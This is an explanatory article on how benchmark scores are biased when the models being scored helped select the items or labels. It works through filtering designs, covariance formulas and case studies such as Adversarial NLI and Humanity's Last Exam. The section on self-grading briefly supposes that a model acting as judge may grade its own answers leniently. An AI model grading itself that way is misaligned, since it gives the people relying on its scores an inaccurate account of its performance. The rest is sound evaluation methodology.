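# Scoring a model on benchmark cases it helped to select

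## How does a model come to help choose the cases it is tested on?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases, called items, that researchers use to measure an AI model and compare it with others. Each item has a label, which is the answer recorded as correct. A person or program supplied that label, so it can be wrong. To score a model, a researcher runs it on every item and counts the answers that match the labels. A model that matches the label on 870 of 1,000 items has an accuracy of 87%. Companies quote these figures when they release a model, and officials and customers rely on them when they decide what a model is fit for.

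Benchmark builders often use models to select difficult items and draft labels, then report results for some of the same models. An accuracy figure is harder to interpret when the model being scored helped produce the items or labels.

### Why builders look for hard items

A test stops being informative when every model does well on it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) justified the much harder set of 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* by pointing out that leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. By August 2026, the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though a developer can also leave out a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

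The trouble is partly that small gaps between models can be due to chance. If two models score 95% and 96% on 1,000 items and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce the one-point gap. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built an index on this idea and applied it to 60 language benchmarks. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with an estimate of the standard error that discounts the size of large test sets. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors. They suggest using harder examples and larger test sets, among other remedies.

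*MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 96.0% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.4%. On the harder text questions of MedXpertQA itself, the two models scored 44.7% and 37.8%. Both had far more room to improve, and the gap between them nearly doubled.

The other reason is the cost of human labelling. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not," and a physician may have to read a patient's chart to settle a single label. Outside medicine, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *RPC-Bench*, a benchmark about research papers, using annotators with master's degrees. They needed five to six minutes per question, and the budget covered only the validation and test sets.

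Suppose a physician is paid to label 1,000 items at ten minutes each, which takes 167 hours. If every model of interest answers the same 900 items correctly, 150 of those hours are spent on items that don't distinguish between the models. Running a model over the items first costs very little by comparison, and it gives at least a rough idea of which 100 the physician should label.

### Where the model enters

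In an invented test item, a 70-year-old man with pneumonia is confused, has a blood urea of 9 mmol per litre, breathes 24 times a minute and has a blood pressure of 125/75. The question is what he scores on CURB-65, a severity scale that gives one point each for confusion, urea above 7, a breathing rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A physician works out the answer as 3, which becomes the item's label. The item joins the candidate pool, the set of items from which the builders will choose the benchmark's cases. The builders also have a selecting model, whose outputs help decide which items enter the benchmark. This model leaves out the point for age and answers 2.

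The most direct use of that wrong answer is adversarial filtering, in which the builders run the selecting model over an existing pool of items and remove the ones it gets right. The pneumonia item stays because the model answered 2 instead of the correct answer, 3. Although the model's answers determine which items remain, people still write or approve the questions and labels. They also decide how many models to run, how many must succeed before an item is removed, and whether anyone inspects the remaining items.

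These rules vary. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests question answering over a body of documents, began this step with 246 questions. Its builders ran two agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and left the questions both answered correctly out of the hard set, which reduced it to 133. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, discards multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet answer correctly, and people then check the rest for invented content and duplicates. *ARCH-B* (2026) screened 2,200 machine-generated questions with four models and sent the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly to manual review. All four models missed 147 of these, which the paper notes may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

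*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adversarial filtering, which works on questions that already exist, from model-in-the-loop collection, where the model answers while people are still writing questions. In the paper's version of the second method, an annotator reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer, and the model then gives its own answer. If the two answers overlap in wording by more than a set threshold, the model's answer counts as correct and the annotator tries again. Otherwise, the question goes forward. Up to three other people then try to answer it, and the builders keep it in the validation and test sets only if at least one of these people gives the annotator's answer.

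A physician writing the pneumonia item this way might state the man's age, see the model answer 3, and try again with a date of birth and a date of admission in place of the age. If the model now answers 2, the second version goes into the benchmark. The model therefore affects how items are worded as well as which ones are kept, because writers learn what makes it fail. People still control the question, the label and the check that a human can answer it. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the same principle to collect *Adversarial NLI*, a test of whether one text follows from another. Phan and colleagues screened questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* in a similar way. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and only the roughly 13,000 questions that stumped the models reached expert reviewers.

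Both designs assume that when the model and the label differ, the model is probably wrong, whereas disagreement sampling leaves open which is wrong. Builders choose items on which a model disagrees with a label, a person or another model, and usually send them for adjudication, in which people decide the correct label. Suppose the person who labelled the pneumonia item forgot the point for age and recorded 2, while a better model answered 3. The mismatch would send the item to a physician, who would correct the label. If the model had made the same mistake as the labeller, nobody would have checked the label.

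Ye and colleagues used this design on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical score calculations much like the pneumonia item. They had an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score five times and kept a new label if at least four runs agreed. They then ranked the test items by the gap between old and new labels, drew 50 from that ranking and gave each to one of three physicians, who saw neither label. Withholding the labels is a form of blinding, which means hiding from annotators what the model answered and why the item was chosen. Before any labels exist, builders can also sample items on which two models disagree. This saves the most expert time, because experts never review the items on which the models agree.

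In agreement filtering, by contrast, the builders keep only the items on which the model's answer matches the label. They do this for quality control, since a question that a strong model gets "wrong" may be a bad question. This rule removes the pneumonia item when the model answers 2, even though the label is right and the model has made a mistake. People choose the model and the pass mark, and they may or may not look at the rejected items.

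*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes running 36 models on a set of teaching questions. Most of the models missed about 10% of the questions. The builders inspected these, found ambiguous wording and multiple correct answers, and dropped those questions. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) relies more heavily on a model and keeps only physics problems that GPT-5 solves. The problems are for training, and the paper warns that the filter would probably favour GPT-5's family if anyone used them as a benchmark.

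*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies the same filter in AI safety. It uses multiple-choice questions in which one option is misaligned, meaning that it reflects a bad tendency the test is meant to detect. Three leading models answer each candidate question ten times, and the question is removed if any of them picks the misaligned option more than 20% of the time. The paper treats such a result as strong evidence that the question is ambiguous. That may usually be right, but the filter would also remove a clear question on which one of those models really does prefer the misaligned option.

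Finally, a model can suggest a label before anyone has assigned one. It proposes 2 for the pneumonia item, perhaps with some plausible working, and the physician accepts or corrects it. The physician makes the final decision, but only after seeing the suggestion. Seeing a suggested answer can pull a person's judgment toward it, an effect called anchoring.

In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, physicians review error labels that a system has proposed, and a second physician checks their corrections. A model-consistency filter then helps determine which labels the builders release, so model output comes both before and after the human judgment. In *RPC-Bench*, annotators chose between two anonymised drafts, one from GLM-4-Plus and one from DeepSeek-V3, or wrote their own if neither was good enough. In the validation and test sets, people supplied about 66% of the answers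 but only 19% of the questions.

### What is circular about it

An accuracy score depends on a list of items, their labels and the model's answers:

accuracy = (items on which the model's answer matches the label) ÷ (items in the benchmark)

A model's score should depend on the model only through the answers it gives at test time. In all five designs, the score also depends on the model's earlier outputs, because they helped determine the benchmark's items or labels. In adversarial filtering, for example, those outputs affect an item's inclusion probability, which is the chance that the item enters the benchmark from the candidate pool. With one selecting model and no further review, the pneumonia item has an inclusion probability of 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if the model got it right.

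The published score usually comes from a rerun, in which the selecting model or a retrained copy produces a new set of answers. These can differ from the first run's answers, but the two sets are far from independent. The score therefore depends both on how well the model does the task and on how the builders used its earlier answers. Whether this raises or lowers the score depends on the design, since keeping the cases the model failed has the opposite effect from discarding them.

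Some researchers exclude the models that helped select the cases when they average results. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed reading questions that two of three models could answer without the passage. They later measured how much accuracy models lose on that benchmark without the passage, averaging over the eight models that had taken no part in the filtering.

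This problem is different from training on test data, also known as contamination or leakage, though people sometimes confuse the two. In leakage, benchmark items or close copies of them get into the training data, and the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. But a model that has never trained on the pneumonia item can still be the reason the item is in the test. The usual defences against leakage therefore do not prevent selection effects. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but a private question that was included because models failed it is as much a product of selection as a public one. Chen and colleagues address the two problems separately. They reserve papers from 2024 for the test set to guard against leakage, and rely on human review of the questions and answers to guard against circularity.

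Self-grading happens after the cases are selected. Many benchmarks use a model as a judge, to decide whether a free-form answer means the same as the label. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses OpenAI's o3-mini, which is also one of the models under test, so it grades its own answers as well as those of other models. Such a judge may be lenient towards its own answers, but its grading doesn't affect which questions are on the exam or what their labels are. An impartial grader would remove any leniency but wouldn't change the selection. If the pneumonia item is in the benchmark because the model once answered 2, it stays there however fairly someone grades the next answer.

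## Does the selection raise or lower the model's score?

The selecting model answered 2 for the pneumonia item, where the label is 3. Whether it repeats the mistake on the finished benchmark depends on the cause. If it never learned about the point for age, it will answer 2 on every run. If it knows the rule but sometimes skips it, it might answer 3 on four runs out of ten, because a language model's output is partly random.

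Two numbers per item are enough to work out the effect on the score. Let q be the model's chance of answering the item correctly, and let s be the item's inclusion probability. Assume for now that every label is correct, though in practice some are wrong, and that nobody changes a label after selection. The model's expected score on the selected items is then

expected score = mean(q) + Cov(q, s) ÷ mean(s)

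Here mean(q) is the average of q over the whole candidate pool, which is the model's accuracy before selection, and mean(s) is the share of the pool that enters the benchmark. Cov(q, s) is the covariance of q and s, defined as the mean of q × s minus mean(q) × mean(s). It is positive when items the model tends to get right are more likely to enter, negative when they are less likely to enter, and zero when q and s are unrelated. The second term is the bias, and it has the same sign as the covariance.

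The formula follows from the definition of covariance. On average, an item adds s items to the benchmark and q × s correct answers, so the score is mean(q × s) ÷ mean(s). Since mean(q × s) equals mean(q) × mean(s) + Cov(q, s), dividing by mean(s) gives the formula. This requires the model's new answers to be independent of the selection once q and s are fixed. The formula is also slightly approximate for a small benchmark whose size varies by chance.

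Survey statisticians have used the same expression for decades to study people who don't reply. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit it to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem. In their version, s is a person's chance of responding and q is the quantity of interest, such as income. They tested it on residents of Solna, in Sweden, whose incomes they already had from the tax agency. About 41% replied. The average income was about 352,000 kronor in the sample and 383,000 among those who replied. In a second survey, of a university psychology department, only 28% replied, yet respondents and nonrespondents had almost identical average salaries. A low inclusion rate does not by itself bias the score. If builders choose items at random, s is the same for every item, the covariance is zero, and the expected score is the model's ordinary accuracy however few items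 they keep.

In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove an identity of the same form for online advertising and measure the bias in a working system. A model at Microsoft predicted how likely each advertisement was to be relevant, and its predictions were within a point of the truth on average. Later filters removed some of the advertisements, and for those that remained, the same predictions were more than 7 points too high. The filters had used information that the model's score did not capture and that was related to the model's errors.

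Collecting a larger pool of candidate items doesn't reduce the bias either, and it makes the biased score look more precise. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes the same problem in a survey with about 250,000 responses a week, whose size narrowed the error bars around a wrong figure.

### Keeping failures and keeping successes

For example, a pool of 1,000 items might contain 500 easy ones, which the selecting model always answers correctly, and 500 hard ones, each of which it answers correctly 40% of the time. The model's accuracy is then 70%. On a typical first run, it answers all 500 easy items and 200 of the hard ones correctly, and misses the other 300 hard ones.

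Suppose the builders keep those 300 failures, as in adversarial filtering. If they score the model on the answers they used for selection, it scores 0%, because they removed every item it got right. If they rerun the model, it has a 40% chance of answering each item correctly, so it gets about 120 of the 300 right, or about 40%.

Now suppose the benchmark includes only the 700 items the model got right, as in agreement filtering. The recorded score is 100%. On a rerun, the model gets the 500 easy items right again but only about 80 of the 200 hard ones, so it scores about 580 out of 700, or 83%.

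The formula gives the same rerun scores. When the builders keep failures, s is 0 for an easy item and 0.6 for a hard one, so mean(s) is 0.3. The mean of q × s is 0.12, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.09. Dividing by 0.3 gives a bias of −30 points. When they keep successes, s equals q, so the covariance is +0.09 and mean(s) is 0.7, which gives a bias of +13 points. The covariances are equal in size because both rules split the same items by the same answers. Keeping failures distorts the score more because an accurate model has fewer failures than successes, so the covariance is divided by a smaller mean(s).

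### Why a rerun moves back towards 70%

The rise from 0% to 40% and the fall from 100% to 83% are both examples of regression to the mean. When people select extreme results that are partly due to luck, a second measurement tends to be less extreme. The model failed the 300 items partly because they are hard and partly because of bad luck. On a rerun, the score rises to 40% because the bad luck doesn't carry over, but it stays well below 70% because the items are still hard.

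How far it recovers depends on how much of the model's record is luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into two parts. Data variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. In the worked example the total is 0.21, of which 0.09 is data variance and 0.12 is prediction variance. The data share, 0.09 ÷ 0.21 or about 43%, is known as the intraclass correlation. With a little algebra, the rerun scores depend only on this share and the model's accuracy:

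rerun score on kept failures = accuracy × (1 − intraclass correlation)

rerun score on kept successes = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × intraclass correlation

Two other models with 70% accuracy show the extremes. The first answers the same 700 items correctly and the same 300 incorrectly on every run, so its intraclass correlation is 1 and it scores 0% on every rerun of its kept failures. The second has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, so its intraclass correlation is 0. Its failures are due to chance alone, which makes them a random sample of the pool, and it scores 70% when rerun on them.

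Real models seem to be nearer the first of these, at least in coding. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 between models, with a median of 0.744. At the median, a model with 70% accuracy would score about 18% when rerun on its own failures, and across the range it would score from about 4% to 29%. The worked example, at 40%, therefore involves more luck than any of these models showed. But the experiment used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and a higher temperature would bring the rerun score closer to the model's ordinary accuracy.

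In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) found regression to the mean in an AI benchmark. The benchmark runs coding agents on tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts, to measure how much the skills help. Each agent had at most three runs per task in each condition. Zhang and Long set aside one run from each condition and used the others to select groups of results. In one group, the agents had already done well without skills, and adding skills appeared to lower their scores by 16.1 percentage points. On the runs set aside, the loss was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They selected a second group because skills had appeared to do harm. In that group, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on the runs set aside, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 16.8, so some of the loss recurred.

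Their paper also includes a small calculation that shows how luck can look like a gain. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time, with or without skills. It will pass three runs in a row about 34% of the time. A rule that switches the skills off after three passes, and counts those same three passes as its result, records 100% in those cases, though the true rate is still 70%. Over many such tasks, the rule appears to add about 10 points without changing the agent's true pass rate.

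### What happens to other models

A second model can have the same 70% accuracy but struggle with different items. Suppose it also has 500 items it always gets right and 500 it gets right 40% of the time, but its hard items are unrelated to the selecting model's. Then about half of the 300 kept failures are easy for the second model. It gets those 150 right, plus 60 of the other 150, and scores 70%. In the formula, its q is unrelated to s, so the covariance is zero. On a rerun of the kept failures, the selecting model scores 30 points lower than the second model, even though they are equally accurate on all 1,000 items.

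Unrelated errors are an extreme case, since the same items are often hard for different models. Suppose three quarters of the selecting model's hard items are also hard for the second model. Of the 300 kept failures, 225 are then hard for the second model and 75 are easy. It gets the 75 easy items and 90 of the hard ones right, for a total of 165, or 55%. If exactly the same items are hard for both models, the second scores 40%, as the selecting model does on a rerun. The more the errors overlap, the closer the second model's score is to the selecting model's, whether the selection raises or lowers that score.

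| Model, with 70% accuracy on the pool | Score on kept failures | Score on kept successes |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting model, recorded answers | 0% | 100% |
| Selecting model, rerun | 40% | 83% |
| Second model, same hard items | 40% | 83% |
| Second model, three quarters of hard items shared | 55% | 76% |
| Second model, unrelated errors | 70% | 70% |

The recorded answers score 0% on the kept failures because the items were kept for those answers being wrong. Even a model with exactly the same weaknesses would score higher on these items, because some of the recorded answers were wrong only by chance.

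The evidence suggests that most pairs of real models belong somewhere between the third and last rows of the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies. The table depends on a slightly different quantity, which is how often two models fail the same item, whether or not their wrong answers match.

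*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a measure that comes closer, because it counts both how often two models fail together and whether they give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks and scaled the results so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could shorten their responses together. The average shared-failure score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. So even quite different models share more failures than chance would produce, though their score is far below the maximum.

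When two models' errors overlap only partly, the worse model can score higher on the selected cases. A model with 60% accuracy and unrelated errors would score 60% on the kept failures, 20 points above the selecting model's rerun, although it is 10 points worse on the pool. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that adversarial filtering rewards models for being "different without being better". A new model can move up the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the selecting model or by making different ones, because the filter removes the items that would expose those different errors. They add that a developer could do this on purpose, for example by avoiding the data that went into the selecting model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found no case in its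 tests in which a model rose in rank when the filter was built on the same pretrained model.

### When builders keep the items on which two models disagree

Disagreement sampling selects the items on which two models give different answers. If the items are yes/no questions, exactly one model is right on each selected item, so their recorded scores always sum to 100%. If one model scores above 50%, the other scores below 50%, however good they both are.

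Suppose the first model has 90% accuracy on a pool of 1,000 yes/no items, the second has 88%, and they disagree on 100 items. The first model got 20 more items right overall. All of that lead has to come from the 100 items where they differ, so it was right on 60 of them and the second model on 40. Their scores on the selected items are 60% and 40%. On the other 900 items they were both right 840 times and both wrong 60 times. In general,

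first model's score = 50% + (difference in accuracy) ÷ (2 × share of items on which they disagree)

The two scores depend only on the difference between the models' accuracies and the share of items on which they disagree. Two models at 60% and 58% that disagree on 10% of items would also score 60% and 40%. If the models at 90% and 88% disagreed on only 4% of items, they would score 75% and 25%, and if they disagreed on 20%, they would score 55% and 45%.

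Disagreement can be common. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compared pairs of runs by different models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. On average, one run succeeded and the other failed on 21% of the problems. If builders keep only the problems that one run solves and the other doesn't, the two runs' scores sum to 100%, as they do with yes/no questions.

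Both scores fell in the first example because items on which two good models disagree are harder than average for each of them. But selection can also raise the stronger model's score. If one model has 90% accuracy, the other has 70%, and they disagree on 22% of items, the stronger model is right on 21 of every 22 disagreements, so it scores about 95% on those items and the weaker model scores about 5%.

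The selection keeps the models in the same order but widens the gap between them, from 2 points on the pool to 20 points on the selected items. Both gaps are equally strong evidence of a difference between the models, because both come from the same 60 to 40 split on the items where the models disagree. The 900 items on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

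These sums hold only for the answers that the builders used to find the disagreements. Suppose they run two copies of the selecting model from the earlier example on yes/no items, with the same chances of a correct answer. The copies always agree on the easy items and disagree on about 240 of the 500 hard ones. On those 240, each copy has a recorded score of about 50%. On a rerun, each has a 40% chance of answering each of those items correctly, so their expected scores sum to 80%. On questions with more than two options, the recorded scores can also sum to less than 100%, because two models can give different wrong answers.

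### Why later progress can look faster than it is

A benchmark usually stays in use for years after its builders choose the items, so the selection bias also affects how people read the trend in scores. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (June 2026), Shashwat Goel argues against the common advice to make scores as low as possible at launch. Goel imagines builders who test a leading model, keep only the 30% of items it gets wrong, and launch the benchmark with that model scoring 0%. People share the benchmark online as proof that language models can't do the task. A new model that is no better, but whose errors are unrelated to the old model's, should then score 70%. Anyone following the benchmark would see a 70-point jump even though there had been no progress.

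That figure assumes that items are independent draws and that errors are uncorrelated, which Goel himself calls a "grave sin" because neither is true in practice. Many of the discarded items may really be easier, given how people currently build models, in which case the remaining ones would be hard for a new model too. But he claims that even some randomness makes benchmark scores grow faster than the underlying ability.

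The worked example supports his claim and shows two separate effects. Suppose a new model gets the hard items right 50% of the time, up from 40%. Its accuracy on the pool rises from 70% to 75%. On the kept failures, the published scores go from 0% to 50%. The old model would have gained 40 of those 50 points from a rerun. The other 10 are real improvement, but they correspond to only 5 points on the pool, because the builders removed the easy items, which both models always get right.

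That second effect is what a harder test produces, and most builders want it. The 40 points are an artefact, and their size depends on how strongly a model's errors correlate across runs. At the median intraclass correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured, a rerun would recover about 18 points for a model with 70% accuracy. A different model of equal ability would probably recover more, since its errors would only partly overlap with the first model's. If models failed the same items on every run, there would be no artefact, and any rise from 0% would mean a new model had solved something the old one couldn't.

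Goel worries that when many benchmarks work this way, people learn to dismiss large gains because the gains don't match their own experience of the models. He advises builders to find out what makes the items they keep harder than the ones they remove, and whether that is the ability they meant to test. Later progress on the benchmark will mostly be progress on whatever makes the kept items harder.

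## How far does a model's score fall on questions kept because it failed them?

In the worked example, a model with 70% accuracy scored 0% on its recorded failures and 40% on a rerun, but those figures came from invented probabilities. Two studies published in 2020 measured the same effect on real models. The models were tiny by present standards and trained for a single task, so the researchers could train more copies and see how many of the failures recurred.

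### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues worked on natural language inference, in which a model labels a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, based on a short passage. They gave a paid writer a passage and one of these labels, and asked for a statement that fitted the label but that the model would mislabel. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model labelled the statement correctly, the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. Two other people then judged each statement the model had mislabelled, and a third broke ties. Only statements that passed this check could enter the test sets.

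In the first of three rounds, the writers worked against BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In the second and third, they faced RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, which the researchers had also trained on statements from the earlier rounds. The researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random seeds and picked one at random each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

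| Model | Ordinary test (SNLI) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, used to collect round 1 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, used to collect round 2 | 92.8% | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, used to collect round 3 | 92.9% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

BERT's 0% on round 1 follows from how the statements were collected. A trained classifier of this kind gives the same answer every time, so on the test it repeats the wrong answers that got the statements selected. RoBERTa could score above zero on its own rounds because the copy that misjudged a statement was only one of several.

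Even so, the scores of 19.3% and 20.4% are very low. During round 2, RoBERTa agreed with the writer's label on about 83% of all the statements writers tried. If the copies' errors had been independent, the other copies should have got most of the kept statements right. By the rerun formula, a score of 19.3% implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.77, close to the median of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues found for coding models. The comparison is rough because a set of copies is different from one model run repeatedly.

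The three labels are equally common in the test sets, so random guessing would score 33%. Nie and colleagues conclude from the scores below that level that the writers had found weaknesses of this type of model, not just of one copy. If the statements were merely too hard, the model would guess and still score about 33%. A score of 19% means that the statements draw it towards wrong answers, and keeping only the ones it got wrong is an effective way to collect such statements.

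The table also gives a rough idea of how much of the loss is specific to the selecting model. BERT is weaker than RoBERTa on ordinary tests, but it scored 28.9% on round 2, almost 10 points more than the RoBERTa model that the writers had worked against. The standard error of that gap is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

A version of RoBERTa trained without the round 1 data scored 24.2% on round 2. Adding that data raised RoBERTa's score on round 1 from 54.0% to 68.7% but lowered its score on round 2 to 19.3%, probably because the round 2 writers were looking for the errors of the version with the added data. If so, being the version they targeted would account for a drop of about 5 points, and being a RoBERTa model at all would account for about 5 more. The second figure is probably too low because it comes from a comparison with BERT, whose weaker skills would have held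 its score down. In round 3, the gap between the RoBERTa used to select the questions and the version from the round before was only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

### Training the same model again

Bartolo and colleagues tested more directly how far a failure is specific to one copy of a model. They trained three models on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. BiDAF, an older design, gave exactly the right answer to 65.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions, BERT to 82.7% and RoBERTa to 86.9%.

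Annotators then wrote questions against each model separately, with the threshold for overlap in wording set at 40%. They beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The three resulting collections each have 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

As expected, each original model answered none of the questions in its own validation and test sets exactly right. The researchers then trained each model ten more times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples.

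| Model | Original copy | New copies, validation set | New copies, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 15.7% | 16.1% |

The new copies recovered between 10.7 and 19.7 points, and the ten runs of each model varied little, with a standard deviation of about one point. The recovered points reflect chance failures of one trained copy. A question can enter BERT's collection because the order of the training examples left that copy unable to answer it, though BERT would have answered it if trained in another order. On average, about a fifth of BERT's questions were of this kind.

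A typical new copy also fails the other four fifths, so the cause must be something all the copies share. It could be BERT's design, the SQuAD training data or the difficulty of the questions, and retraining BERT can't show which. The questions were hard for people too. A second person's answer exactly matched the annotator's only 58% to 64% of the time, depending on the collection, so RoBERTa's 16% on its own test set is better compared with the human figure of 59% than with 100%.

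On the questions collected against RoBERTa, a BERT trained on SQuAD scored 17.3%, about the same as the new copies of RoBERTa. This suggests that most of RoBERTa's remaining drop in score was common to both models. On the questions collected against BERT, RoBERTa scored 31.3%, while new copies of BERT scored 18.9% in one set of training runs and 24.4% in another. Some of BERT's failures therefore seem to be particular to BERT, although RoBERTa may also just be better at these questions.

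The new copies also provide a baseline for judging improvement. When the researchers trained BERT on 10,000 of the questions collected against it, it scored 37.4% on the test questions from the same collection. Only about half of this 37-point rise from the original 0% came from learning to answer such questions, because a new random seed alone raised BERT's score by 19 points.

### The models that screened Humanity's Last Exam

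Researchers can't retrain a large commercial model from a new random seed to check a benchmark, so most of the evidence on recent language models comes from comparing models that helped choose the questions with models that didn't.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before its contributor could submit it. They also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. Short-answer questions could go forward only if every model got them wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The scores below come from the original paper and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the later version in *Nature*.

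| Model | Helped screen the questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
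| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

Phan and colleagues say the screening models scored above zero because models answer inconsistently from one run to the next and can guess on multiple-choice questions. Guessing could account for most of the lowest scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so a model that only guessed on these would score up to 4.8% on the whole exam. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that.

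Other changes after the screening may also have raised the scores. Expert reviewers worked with contributors to refine the questions, and the reviewers' instructions mention that models often get a question right once its mathematical formatting is improved. GPT-4o marked the answers during screening, but o3-mini marked them for the published scores, so an answer that GPT-4o wrongly rejected could later count as correct. Phan and colleagues decided not to filter the questions again, and caution that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

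They also acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The screening blocked roughly four in five of the 70,000 attempts, so most of the questions contributors tried could be answered by at least one model. But the attempts included early drafts that contributors later made harder, and the pass rate describes the models as a group. Calculating how much selection lowered GPT-4o's score would require its own accuracy on all 70,000 attempts.

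### How models outside the screening compare

If screening lowered these models' scores, models of similar ability that took no part in it should have done better. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reports scores for several such models on an earlier set of 2,700 questions. Llama 3.2 90B scored 5.5%, Qwen2-VL-72B 4.7%, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash 4.2% each, all with margins of error just under one point. On most tests, two of the screening models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, would clearly beat the older Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash respectively, but here each pair scores about the same.

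The scores could be level because the screening removed the questions on which the stronger model had an advantage, or because the exam was so hard that all four models were guessing. Llama's lead of almost 3 points over GPT-4o is better evidence of a selection effect, since GPT-4o was probably the more capable model. But the two were scored on slightly different sets of questions, and their scores are low enough for guessing to matter.

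DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini came out in January 2025, after contributors had written most of the questions. On text questions, R1 scored 8.5% and o1 7.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. On MedXpertQA's medical questions, o1 scored 7 points higher than R1. The screening may have removed a similar lead here, but the two exams cover such different subjects that the comparison is only weak evidence.

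The lead of o3-mini over o1 is larger, and the scores by subject help explain it. On text questions, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics against o1's 7.4%, and 15.3% in physics against 6.9%. Both scored 8.4% in computer science, and o3-mini trailed in the humanities, with 5.2% against 8.8%. The same screening rule applied to every subject, so if o3-mini led only because it wasn't used for screening, it should have led in all of them. Most of its lead therefore probably reflects real skill in mathematics and physics. Some of it could still come from selection, because o3-mini might have trailed o1 by more in the humanities on questions screened without either model.

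Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no part in the screening, scored 3.7 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did. Even if the whole difference came from selection rather than greater capability, that would put the effect at only about 3.7 points. Models from other families might gain more, since their errors probably overlap less with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the effect would have to be far larger to explain GPT-5's 25.3%.

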